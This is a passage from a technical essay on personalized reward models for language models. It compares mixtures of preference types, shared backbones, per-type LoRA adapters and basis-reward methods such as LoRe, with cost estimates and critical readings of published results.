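| Average accuracy | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
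|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.659 | 0.763 |
| Ensemble, best heads | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Mixture with constant weights, best heads | about 0.873 | about 0.802 |
| MiCRo, best heads | 0.921 | 0.811 |

Picking the best head for each attribute inflates the score of any model with several heads. For example, a second head that reversed every verdict of the single-head model would add no information, but it would raise the best-head average on RPR from 0.659 to 0.720, because the single head is below chance on clarity, scientific rigor and factual accuracy. A deployed system also has to choose heads without seeing the correct answers. When MiCRo's second-stage router makes that choice, accuracy is 0.822 on RPR and 0.783 on HelpSteer2.

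The single-head baseline trained on RPR is also unusually weak. The same kind of model scores 0.800 on the same RPR test when trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons. Removing the unanimous pairs left the RPR training set full of contradictions, which is the worst case for a single reward. MiCRo trained on preference-700K scores 0.8105 with its router, one point above the single head. That gain is probably a better estimate of what linear heads add on typical preference data than the 40% relative gain on RPR.

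Still, the ensemble had as many heads to pick from and reached only 0.763 on RPR, so the mixture did find real structure. The scores of the individual heads give an idea of what it was:

| Accuracy on RPR | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Creativity | User-friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.333 | 0.573 |
| Head 10 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.264 | 0.573 |
| Head 8 | 0.283 | 0.310 | 0.903 | 0.730 |
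| Head 9 | 0.925 | 0.873 | 0.458 | 0.876 |

Heads 4 and 10 are nearly the same. Most of the others resemble head 8, which prefers creative answers and usually rejects the clearer or more accurate one. Keeping only heads 4, 8 and 9 would give a best-head average of 0.919, against 0.921 for all ten. On HelpSteer2, heads 1, 2 and 5 are within three percentage points of one another on every attribute, and heads 3 and 4 both favor long, complex answers. Heads 3 and 5 alone reach 0.808, against 0.811 for all five. These subsets come from looking at test scores, so a developer couldn't have picked them as well in advance, but they suggest the data support two or three distinguishable types.

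When Shen and colleagues varied K, performance dropped when K was too small, including at K = 5 on RPR, and leveled off as K grew. They conclude that using too many heads does little harm because redundant heads tend to get low weights, and they suggest removing heads whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they measured performance with a best-head average, which is unlikely to fall when there are more heads to choose from.

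K = 5 wasn't enough on RPR, even though three of the ten heads account for nearly the whole result. The extra heads may help with the search, because with ten starting points some head is more likely to end up near each distinct preference. If so, a sensible procedure on stored features is to fit more heads than the data seem to need and remove the duplicates afterward.

### When the types train the backbone together

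Training the backbone along with the heads removes the main limitation, because the features can now adapt to the types. In the M-step, each pair affects a head and the backbone differently. For a pair with feature difference d, gradient descent pushes head k in the direction

γₖ(1 − pₖ) d

and pushes the feature difference itself in the direction

Σₖ γₖ(1 − pₖ) ηₖ

Backpropagation carries the second push into the backbone's parameters. Each head's update involves only its own prediction and responsibility. The backbone's update sums over all heads, with more weight on heads that have larger responsibilities and heads whose predictions are further from the annotator's choice.

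Types that disagree can help each other through this sum, because both need the backbone to tell the two responses apart. Suppose two annotators of opposite types make opposite choices on the same pair, and consider a single feature on which the two responses don't yet differ. Both heads predict 0.5. If the heads' weights on the feature are +1 and −1, the first annotator's choice pushes the difference in that feature up by 0.5. The second annotator's choice also pushes it up by 0.5, because the choice and the head's weight are both reversed.

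Now suppose both heads have a weight of +1, as they might early in training when they are nearly identical. The pushes are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so the backbone learns nothing from this pair about the property that divides the two types. This interference should be worst before the heads have separated, which is a reason to fit them on frozen features first and train the backbone only afterward.

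Types can also interfere with each other because they share a limited set of parameters. Researchers who train one network on several tasks usually say that two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so that a small step along one makes the other objective worse. Suppose the model has two shared parameters, and type 1 improves fastest in the direction (4, 1) and type 2 in the direction (−1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 1), which improves type 1 but harms type 2, although the direction (0, 1) would improve both.

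*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that gradients often conflict when one model is trained by reinforcement learning on several domains. The amount of conflict differs greatly between parts of the network, so the method corrects the gradients module by module. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) corrects the weighted sum of gradients toward directions that help every objective, and limits the correction for objectives with little weight so that they don't dominate the update. Both methods assume that the domains or objectives are known. In a mixture, the gradients depend on estimated responsibilities, so a correction early in training might protect a type that doesn't exist.

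A rare type with 1% of the annotators supplies about 1% of the data that shape the backbone, so a feature that only this type needs will develop slowly, if at all. The type still benefits from the backbone's general knowledge of good answers, which a separate model for that type would lack.

Sharing a trained backbone costs about as much as training one reward model. Each response goes through the network once, forward and back, and the heads add almost nothing. For the five-type example with soft weights:

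| | Separate models | Shared, trained backbone | Shared, frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training state | 640 GB | 128 GB | under 1 MB |
| First epoch | 17 GPU-hours | 3.3 GPU-hours | 1.1 GPU-hours, to compute features |
| Each later epoch | 17 GPU-hours | 3.3 GPU-hours | under a second |

The frozen design also needs 16 GB for the backbone while it computes the features.

Stored features become outdated when the backbone changes. The heads keep adjusting to the current features, so applying them to older vectors gives scores that no version of the model would have produced. Small updates may cause little error, but the error grows with training, and recomputing the vectors takes another 1.1 GPU-hours, a third as much as a training epoch. A developer can avoid this by training the backbone on everyone's pooled comparisons, then freezing it before fitting the types. In the example, one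 epoch of pooled training plus feature extraction takes 4.4 GPU-hours, and any number of mixtures can then use the same vectors.

### Several heads with known objectives

Finding the types and sharing the backbone are separate problems. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, don't need to find the types because each comparison is labeled with its objective. They give a language model one output head per objective, start each head as a slightly perturbed copy of the original, and train the heads and the backbone together with DPO.

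In their mathematics experiment, the objectives were correct answers and engaging explanations, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.711 | 0.501 |
| One head, pooled data | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| Accuracy head | 0.735 | 0.867 |
| Engagement head | 0.727 | 0.884 |

The accuracy head trained on no engagement comparisons, yet its gain in engagement was 95% as large as the engagement head's. The improvement presumably came through the shared backbone. This is a benefit if everyone likes engaging explanations. It is also a risk for a mixture, because two heads can behave almost alike even when every label is correct and each head trains only on its own data.

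A harder test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and only comparisons where helpfulness and honesty favored different answers. Separate reward models scored the responses.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One head, pooled data | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |

Separate heads prevented a collapse, but it's less clear why the single head's performance fell so far. If the contradictory labels had only canceled out, it would have stayed close to the original model. The two specialized heads again differ by only one or two points on each measure, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping contradictory labels out of the same output layer.

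A language-model policy head is larger than a reward head because it has a weight for every combination of feature and vocabulary entry. When Shen, Xia and colleagues ran a second policy head, memory use rose from 14.6 to 15.6 GB and the time per response rose by 13%. The extra gigabyte corresponds to about 500 million two-byte parameters, compared with 4,096 for the linear reward head in the cost example.

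### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO on GPT-2

Bohne and colleagues tested shared backbones with hidden types, but on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their framework can either add a separate output head for each type to a single trained GPT-2 or use a complete GPT-2 for each type. The mixture weights are constant in Mix-DPO and depend on the prompt in MoE-DPO. Both methods compute responsibilities on small batches of pairs.

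For Mix-DPO, they generated completions of movie reviews from 25,000 prompts and labeled pairs of completions by three criteria: positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The model had three components and no information about which criterion produced each label. They then scored completions for 10,000 test prompts.

| | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
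| Shared backbone, mixture | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Shared backbone, head 0 | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Shared backbone, head 1 | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Shared backbone, head 2 | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Shared backbone, weights fixed at 1/3 | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Independent models, mixture | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

The grammar score of 0.465 for independent models is probably an error, so its lead over the shared backbone's 0.241 is weak evidence against sharing. The paper's appendix gives 0.232 for the same independent mixture, with the other two scores unchanged. None of the mixture's three component models scores above 0.243 on grammar, so together they are unlikely to reach 0.465. That figure is also almost exactly twice 0.232, which suggests a mistake in calculation or copying.

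Using the 0.232 figure, the two architectures perform similarly. Independent models lead by 0.010 on sentiment and 0.024 on informativeness, and trail by 0.009 on grammar. The amount of training is uncertain too. The main text reports three epochs for the shared backbone and one for the independent models, while the appendix reports three for the independent models. If the independent models were trained for only one epoch, the comparison understates how well they can perform.

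The responsibilities are a bigger concern. Bohne and colleagues averaged each head's responsibility over the labels from its matching criterion, and the averages ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Although they call this "clear separation", a head with no information about the criterion would average 0.33. Nearly every pair therefore trained all three heads with about equal weight, and the backbone received close to a plain average of their gradients.

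Responsibilities could be low for many pairs even if the heads were well separated, because a single comparison is weak evidence about its type and a completion with better grammar may also be more positive. The heads did differ somewhat, with head 1 well ahead on sentiment. But replacing the learned mixture weights with 1/3 each changed no score by more than 0.008, as expected, since the learned weights were already close to 1/3.

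In the MoE-DPO experiment, Bohne and colleagues mixed 25,000 comparisons of movie reviews with 25,000 of book reviews. The model had two heads on a shared GPT-2, and a linear gating layer set how much weight each head received. They first trained the gating layer to recognize the source of a prompt, which it did with about 65% accuracy.

| Sentiment score | Movies | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.603 | 0.648 |
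| Two heads, frozen gating layer | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Two heads, trainable gating layer | 0.639 | 0.734 |

Both mixtures beat ordinary DPO, and continuing to train the gating layer helped on books. However, the two types didn't conflict, because both groups of comparisons favored positive reviews. The gating layer also started from the true source labels, so the types weren't fully hidden. The gain could come from fitting two subjects separately or just from having a second output head. In either case, it wouldn't show that a shared backbone can serve people who want opposite things.

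## A low-rank adapter for each type

A linear head can only reweight features that the backbone already computes. A low-rank adapter lets each type change the features themselves, without a second copy of the backbone. The reward for type k becomes

rₖ(x, y) = ηₖ · φₖ(x, y)

where φₖ(x, y) is the feature vector that the backbone produces with type k's weights, W + BₖAₖ, in each adapted layer. All types share the frozen matrices W. Training changes only Bₖ, Aₖ and the head ηₖ.

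As with full models, the types can start from a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, which here also serves as the frozen backbone. Each adapter then only has to learn how its type differs from the population. But the adapters need some difference between them at the start, or they will never separate, just as identical DPO policies never do.

### Parameters and memory

A rank-r adapter on a matrix with m inputs and d outputs has r(m + d) parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 transformer layers, each with seven large matrices. Four are in attention, which moves information between tokens, and three are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

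| Matrices in one layer | Inputs | Outputs | Rank-16 adapter, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key, value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| MLP gate, MLP up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| MLP down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 294,912 |

That comes to 1.3 million parameters per layer and 42 million per type, about 0.5% of the backbone. The adapters for five types have 210 million parameters in total, and the five heads add 20,480. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives 0.70 billion for the same model at rank 256, which scales down to 44 million at rank 16. The extra 2 million matches the size of an adapter on the layer that predicts the next word, which a reward model doesn't have.

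At 16 bytes per trainable parameter, the five adapters need 3.4 GB of training state. The backbone has no gradients or optimizer averages, so it needs only 16 GB for its 16-bit weights. The total of about 19 GB fits on one 80 GB GPU, whereas five full models would need 640 GB. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that rank-16 adapters reduce the memory for the larger Llama 3.1 70B from 1,120 GB to 142 GB.

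A saved copy of all five adapters is only 420 MB, so a developer can keep one from every round of EM and return to an earlier one if the types start to merge. If the types are DPO policies, the backbone with its adapters switched off can also serve as the reference model, so the developer doesn't need another 16 GB copy.

Activations still take up memory. The gradient for Aₖ depends on the adapted layer's input, so training must store or recompute that input even though W never changes.

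### Five types still need five passes

Adapters save much less computation than memory. After the first adapted layer, the same token has a different hidden state under each type, so the shared W multiplies different vectors for each type. We can't compute the shared part once and add a small correction per type, because the corrections pass through the network's nonlinear steps and soon affect everything downstream. Scoring the example dataset under five types therefore takes five forward passes, or 5.6 GPU-hours, the same as with five separate models.

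Training an adapter takes about a third less compute than full training. Of the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 compute the layer's output, 2 compute the gradient for its input, and 2 compute the gradient for its weight matrix W. Freezing W removes only the last 2, because the gradient still has to pass through W to reach adapters in earlier layers. For an N by N matrix with a rank-R adapter, Thinking Machines gives the exact count as 2N² + 6NR multiplications per token, against 3N² for full training. With N = 4,096 and R = 16, the ratio is 0.67, which reduces an epoch with soft weights from 17 to 11 GPU-hours.

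Training time may not fall by even that much. Zhu and colleagues timed a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and found that an adapter slowed the forward pass by about 40% and the backward pass by 36%, with little difference between ranks 16 and 32. The adapter does little arithmetic, but it repeatedly reads and writes large activations, which raises memory traffic by up to 2.64 times. Doing two-thirds of the arithmetic at 60% of the speed takes about 1.1 times as long as full training, so an unoptimized adapter run could be no faster. Zhu and colleagues' fused code speeds up the adapted layers by 1.27 times on average, which would lower that ratio to about 0.9.

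The E-step can avoid this slowdown because it doesn't train anything. A developer can add BₖAₖ to W, score the whole dataset at the frozen model's speed, then subtract BₖAₖ and move on to the next type. The documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used adapter library, describes functions for merging and unmerging an adapter in this way.

### Adapting only the top layers

If the adapters start higher up, the types can share all the computation below them. Suppose only the top 30% of layers have adapters. The lower 70% then run once per response, and only the top part runs once per type:

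0.7 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.2 forward passes instead of 5

The savings are even larger in training, because the gradient can stop at the lowest adapted layer. The shared lower layers need 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 operations per parameter per token, and each type adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With soft weights, five types need 7.4 operations, compared with 20 for adapters on every layer and 30 for separate models. This saving requires all five types to train on the same pair at the same time, so that they can share the lower layers' output.

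For the five-type example:

| | Separate models | Adapters, all layers | Adapters, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 40 billion | 210 million | 63 million |
| Weights and training state | 640 GB | 19 GB | 17 GB |
| Scoring all pairs under all types | 5.6 GPU-hours | 5.6 GPU-hours | 2.4 GPU-hours |
| One epoch, soft weights | 17 GPU-hours | 11 GPU-hours | 4.1 GPU-hours |
| One epoch, hard assignment | 3.3 GPU-hours | 2.2 GPU-hours | 1.4 GPU-hours |

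These times come from counting operations, so they leave out the slowdown that Zhu and colleagues measured.

A developer could also save the hidden states at the boundary and never run the lower layers again. The upper layers need every token's state, so this takes the same 820 GB as storing features for a DPO head. Each later scoring pass takes 1.7 GPU-hours instead of 2.4, which is a modest gain for that much storage when there are only five types.

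The drawback is that the types can differ only in what the upper layers can compute from the output of the fixed lower layers. I suspect that is enough for preferences about length, tone or level of detail, since a pretrained model probably represents these properties by two-thirds of the way through its layers. Nobody seems to have tested this cutoff for preference types, but a developer can do so with little compute by comparing the held-out accuracy of one type's adapter at several cutoffs.

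### Several adapters in one batch

With hard assignment, a random batch contains pairs from several types, and each pair has to train a different adapter. Running a separate small batch for every type wastes GPU capacity. *mLoRA*, an early system from 2023, already trained several adapters on one read-only copy of the base model. Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, describe a more recent way to do it:

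1. Put examples for all the adapters in one batch, and record which adapter each example belongs to.
2. At each layer, multiply the whole batch by W in a single operation.
3. Multiply each adapter's own examples by its two small matrices, using grouped operations that handle all the adapters together, and add the results to the output of step 2.
4. In the backward pass, carry gradients through W for the whole batch, but compute each adapter's gradient from its own examples only.

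Each adapter has its own optimizer. When the base model is too large for one GPU, ALTO splits the frozen weights across several GPUs and trains different adapters on each, so the GPUs don't need to exchange adapter gradients.

Soft assignment fits the same scheme. Each pair appears in the batch five times, once per adapter, and each copy's loss is weighted by the corresponding responsibility. Batching keeps the GPU busier but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since each pair still needs five passes.

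Training several adapters together lets each have a small batch while the GPU processes a large one. This is useful because adapters seem to train better with small batches. Zuo and colleagues got the best results with batch sizes of 16 or less, and results worsened beyond 32, both in supervised training of an 8-billion-parameter model and in DPO with a 32-billion-parameter one.

It is unclear how much time this saves a mixture. ALTO's largest reported speedup is 13.8 times, but part of that comes from abandoning weak hyperparameter settings early, and a mixture can't abandon any of its types. In one example from *tLoRA* (2026), batching two jobs raised their combined throughput by 29%, from 1.83 to 2.36, but other groupings can lower throughput. Zhu and colleagues argue that whole training sequences already give a GPU enough work, and that joint training helps mainly by reducing the time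 GPUs spend waiting for one another. If they are right, the five-type example would gain little on a single GPU.

The PEFT library can mix adapters and their heads within a batch, but Hugging Face notes that this works only for inference. Mixed batches therefore can't be used in the M-step, and they don't help much in the E-step, where every pair needs every adapter. A developer who uses only PEFT would train one type at a time, which is simple and, at this scale, not very slow.

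A rare type with, say, 1% of the annotators contributes no pairs to most mixed batches of 16. The optimizer for its adapter should step only after enough of its pairs have accumulated, because Adam keeps moving parameters on old momentum even when the new gradient is zero.

### P-ShareLoRA: one factor shared, one personal

Independent adapters share the backbone but learn their corrections separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, go a step further and share half of each correction. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, gives person i the weights

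W + B·Aᵢ

with one B for everyone and a personal Aᵢ. The adapter first uses Aᵢ to reduce the layer's input to r numbers, then uses B to turn those numbers into a change in the output. Everyone's reward can therefore move a layer's output only along the same r directions, but different inputs can trigger the movement for different people. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the letters A and B, which could trip up anyone implementing it.)

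Earlier work on adapters for several tasks usually shared A instead, because the A matrices from separate training runs tend to resemble each other more than the B matrices do. Liu and colleagues tried both and got better accuracy from sharing B, for every labeler and both models they tested.

They also prove a bound on how much worse a person's policy can be than the policy it is compared with, such as the best one for that person's true reward. The bound is the square root of a sum of four errors:

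- The error in the shared factor shrinks as the total number of comparisons from everyone grows.
- The error in the personal factor shrinks only with that person's own comparisons.
- A third error reflects how much of people's true corrections no common set of r directions can capture. More comparisons from the same people don't reduce it.
- The last is the same kind of misfit for the individual, and it is largest for someone whose preferences need directions that few others use.

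The last two point to a risk for rare types. If the whole population determines the shared directions, the model can fit an unusual group poorly no matter how much data that group labels.

Sharing B also has a limited benefit over independent adapters. In the analysis, the data each person needs grows with r(d + m) for an independent adapter and with r(d/N + m) when N people share B. For square matrices, sharing saves 40% with five people and can never save more than half, because everyone still has to learn a personal Aᵢ. The memory saving is similar. In the cost example, sharing B across five types reduces 210 million parameters to 122 million, which hardly matters beside a 16 GB backbone.

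Liu and colleagues took the five most active labelers from a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each contributed 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for validation, about as much data as a type with 5% of the annotators has in the cost example. They added rank-32 adapters to only the query and key matrices of GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B.

The experiments compared P-ShareLoRA with a single adapter for all labelers, an independent adapter for each labeler, and Park and colleagues' shared-representation method, in which labelers share the first 70% of layers and the rest are personal. P-ShareLoRA came in three versions. One trained the shared and personal factors from the start. The other two started from a single global adapter trained on all labelers' data, one for 0.3 epochs and the other for two. All methods trained for three epochs in total.

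| Average accuracy over five labelers | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Best previous method | 73.25% | 66.13% |
| Best version of P-ShareLoRA | 74.65% | 66.93% |

The best previous method is presumably the one with shared lower layers. The short warm-up worked best on Llama and the long one on GPT-J. Liu and colleagues claim an advantage over all the baselines only for the two versions with a warm-up, which suggests that learning the common preferences first matters as much as the shared factor.

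The gains are small. With 6,190 validation comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the 0.8-point lead on GPT-J could easily be chance. The 1.4-point lead on Llama is more convincing, although it compares the best of three versions with the previous method. The setup may have lowered the accuracy of all the adapters. Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone do clearly worse than adapters on the MLP, even with the same number of parameters. The setup's batch size of 128 is also well above the range that Zuo and colleagues recommend.

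The bigger limitation for a mixture is that Liu and colleagues gave the algorithm every labeler's identity and thousands of that person's choices, so the experiment tests parameter sharing but not the discovery of hidden types. A mixture version would replace the personal Aᵢ with one Aₖ per type and weight each person's comparisons by their responsibilities. The shared B would then learn from everyone even while the assignments were still poor, but it is an open question whether that would help separate the types or blur them together.

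### Adapters for hidden types

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to combine hidden types, responsibilities that EM keeps updating, and a separate adapter reward for each type. Several come close in different ways.

*CARD* (2026) trains one adapter per cluster of users. It forms the clusters once, by applying a frozen text encoder to each user's history, and trains the adapters to imitate users' text rather than predict their comparisons. Unlike an E-step, it never reassigns a user to a cluster whose adapter would better fit that user's choices.

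*CoPL* (2025) trains a reward model on comparisons. The model has one adapter that all users share and several others, which it combines according to a learned vector for each user. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) infers a continuous vector from a few of a user's interactions and uses it to generate the adapter's update. Both methods use a person's behavior to adapt the model, but neither computes the probability that the person belongs to each of K types.

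When the groups are known, it is routine to train a separate adapter for each. For example, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) trained five rank-16 reward models on a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, one for each simulated environment, with 35,000 pairs each. Every pair was labeled with its environment.

An obvious shortcut is to cluster people once and then train an adapter for each cluster, but this works only if the clusters are real. Those found by Shashidhar and colleagues may not have been, and their two group models barely beat a pooled one. They learned an 8-dimensional vector for each of 21 workers, and the most similar pair had a similarity of 0.80, but 21 vectors with random directions would also contain about one pair that similar. They formed the groups using 16-dimensional vectors, for which the highest reported similarity was only 0.45, between a different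 pair of workers.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that EM can sort people with reward models of this size, but it doesn't compare adapters with other designs. The case for adapter mixtures therefore combines results from separate experiments, which show that hard EM can find two opposed groups and that adapters can represent different people's rewards when their identities are known. I expect the combination to work on groups that distinct, but I'm much less sure it works on the weaker differences among real annotators.

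### Choosing the rank

Rank limits how many directions an adapter can change in each layer. If type k's ideal correction needs more directions than the adapter has, some error remains no matter how much data there is for that type. If the rank is too high, the extra directions fit noise.

Arunan (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, analyzes this trade-off for an idealized model. Below the rank that the task needs, there is a floor under the error. Above it, the estimation error grows in proportion to

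r · d / n

for n examples and a d by d matrix. Going from rank 8 to rank 64 therefore multiplies the estimation error by eight. In 168 training runs on small language models, validation loss first fell and then rose with rank in all three settings, and the rise was statistically significant in two of them.

Arunan also gives an estimator that avoids the penalty for excess rank by penalizing the sum of the correction's singular values. As printed, this result conflicts with another theorem in the paper, under which no estimator can do better than r · d / n, so the proofs call for some caution. Ordinary weight decay on both A and B has a similar effect, because the smallest value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 over all factorizations BA of a given correction equals that sum.

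Results on larger models are mixed. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a case with 15,000 examples in which doubling the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 80.3%. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and mostly found that high ranks kept up with full fine-tuning, while low ranks fell behind once the adapter ran out of capacity. But their supervised datasets were rich in information, with a target at every token.

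Comparisons contain far less information, because one choice between two responses provides at most one bit. The 100,000 choices in the cost example therefore provide at most 100,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers has 2.6 million parameters. Thinking Machines use this kind of argument to explain why rank 1 was enough in their reinforcement learning experiments, where each attempt also yields about one bit. If the argument also holds for reward models, an adapter for a preference type always has enough storage capacity, and a low rank fails only when the type's preferences can't be represented with so few directions.

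By the same count, even a rank-1 adapter has enough parameters to memorize every label and so lock in its current members, as an unpenalized linear head can. Developers should therefore choose each type's rank by accuracy on held-out choices. Rank 8 or 16 on all layers is a reasonable start. If memory or data is tight, adapting only the MLP matrices shrinks a rank-16 adapter from 42 to 28 million parameters, and Thinking Machines found no loss from leaving out the attention matrices.

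Other settings can matter more than rank. Zuo and colleagues ran DPO on a 32-billion-parameter model with 60 combinations of settings, and accuracy ranged from about 53% to nearly 80%. Thinking Machines found that adapters need a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and that the best rate hardly depends on the rank if the correction is divided by r. A developer can therefore tune the learning rate once, on pooled data, and then vary the rank.

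A lower rank can't fully make up for a shortage of data. If a type with 20% of the annotators uses rank 16, a type with 1% would need a rank of 0.8, below the minimum of 1, to have the same ratio of r · d to n. Starting from the pooled reward and penalizing large corrections helps by keeping a type with little data close to that reward. To reliably learn how a rare type differs from the pooled reward, the model needs to fit far fewer parameters for that type than even a rank-1 adapter contains.

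## Rewards combined from shared components

If people differ only in how much they care about the same few qualities, a model can describe each person with a handful of numbers. A basis model makes this assumption. It drops the K discrete types and gives each person i a weighted sum of K shared basis rewards:

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ(x, y)

Here wᵢₖ is how much basis reward k counts for person i, not the share of people who belong to a type. Someone who mostly wants accurate answers but also likes brief ones might have a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity.

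### LoRe: shared basis rewards and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit a basis model in five steps:

1. Run a frozen reward model over the dataset once and save its 4,096 features for each response.
2. Add K linear heads, each of which turns the features into one basis reward.
3. Give each user K weights, all at least zero and adding up to 1.
4. Train the heads and all the users' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward. Average the loss within each user first, so that every user counts equally.
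5. When a new user arrives, freeze the heads and fit only that user's K weights to a few comparisons.

The network is the same as in a mixture with a frozen backbone and K heads, except for the rule that combines the heads. In the example with 1,000 annotators, the five heads and the annotators' weights have 25,480 parameters in total. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model with eight basis rewards to 200 people in about three minutes on a CPU, once they had computed the features.

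Step 5 is a convex problem because the heads are frozen, so each comparison gives K known score differences and only their weights are unknown. Step 4 learns the weights and the heads together. Since it multiplies one by the other, the problem isn't convex, and the result can depend on the starting point.

LoRe is closely related to hard assignment. If every user had to put all their weight on one basis reward, step 4 would assign each user to the reward that best explains their choices. This is Park and colleagues' clustering objective, apart from the averaging within users. LoRe instead lets users divide their weight among basis rewards.

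Because weights can't be negative, a model with one basis reward ranks responses identically for everyone, so it can't represent two people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues showed this on simulated users. LoRe with one basis reward was 51% accurate, while a version that allowed negative weights reached 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two basis rewards, because one could be the reverse of the other. A developer who keeps weights non-negative therefore needs up to two basis rewards for every quality that people disagree about.

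*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also combines base rewards linearly, and chooses each question for a new user based on their earlier answers. P-ShareLoRA, from Liu and colleagues, shares half of each adapter inside the backbone rather than whole rewards.

### Averaging rewards and averaging probabilities

Let Δrₖ be the difference between two responses' scores under reward k. The two models predict the choice differently:

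- Type mixture: P = Σₖ wₖ sigmoid(Δrₖ)
- Basis model: P = sigmoid(Σₖ wₖ Δrₖ)

Suppose two equally weighted rewards have score differences of 4 and 0. The type mixture averages the corresponding probabilities, 0.98 and 0.50, and predicts 0.74. The basis model averages the score differences to get 2 and predicts 0.88.

The first number is the probability that a stranger picks the first response when half the population strongly prefers it and the other half doesn't care. This probability can't exceed 0.75, however strong the first half's preference, because the indifferent half picks at random. The second number is the probability for one person who cares equally about both qualities. A large enough advantage on one quality can bring that probability close to 1.

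A choice also affects the models' later predictions differently. Suppose the stranger picks the first response and then sees another pair with the same score differences. The first choice raises the probability that they belong to the strong-preference type from 0.50 to 0.66, so the type mixture now predicts 0.82. The basis model still predicts 0.88, because it treats the person's weights as known.

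Averaging rewards instead of probabilities can reverse a prediction. In the earlier example from *The Sign Estimator*, where a majority mildly likes an option and a minority strongly dislikes it, averaging probabilities correctly predicts that the option wins 51% of comparisons. Averaging rewards predicts 9%, which would be right only for a single person with those mixed feelings.

The basis model needs no E-step because it has no hidden type to sum over. A person's weights are ordinary parameters, like the heads, and the log-likelihood is a sum of log sigmoid terms with no sum inside the logarithm. Gradient descent can therefore update all the parameters at once, with no responsibilities that become outdated as the parameters change.

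If each basis reward is a separate large model, however, the models must be trained together rather than one at a time, because all K scores enter the same sigmoid and the gradient for one reward depends on the current scores of the others. The five separate models in the earlier example would therefore need all 640 GB of training state at once. Linear heads on a shared backbone avoid this problem.

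A formula between the two also exists. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use

P = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the weighted mean of the K score differences and v is their weighted variance. When the basis rewards disagree, v grows and the prediction moves toward 0.5. In the example above, m is 2 and v is 4, which gives 0.78. That is closer to the type mixture's 0.74 than to the basis model's 0.88, as one would expect, since the formula approximates an average of probabilities over a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

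When Lee and colleagues trained with a plain average of rewards instead of this formula, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.6% on simulated users and from 61.8% to 58.2% on a dataset of real users. This is some evidence that averaging rewards makes a model too confident when a person's weights are uncertain. However, a single shared reward reached 60.1% on the real users, which is better than plain averaging, so the other settings may have suited only the full method.

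### LoRe's accuracy and three reruns

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. They trained the basis rewards on data from seen users and fit each unseen user's weights from only a few of that user's comparisons.

- PersonalLLM has simulated users. Ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and each user is a random weighting of those ten models. There were 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with 9 each.
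- Reddit TLDR has real workers' comparisons of post summaries. There were 20 seen workers, with 100 or 150 comparisons each, and 20 unseen workers with 50 each.
- PRISM has ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. After filtering, there were 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with about four comparisons each.

They chose the number of basis rewards by cross-validation from candidates between 2 and 50, but don't report the values selected. The single reward below is one linear head on the same features.

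| Accuracy, seen / unseen users | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons | 60.0% / 60.0% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| PRISM | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

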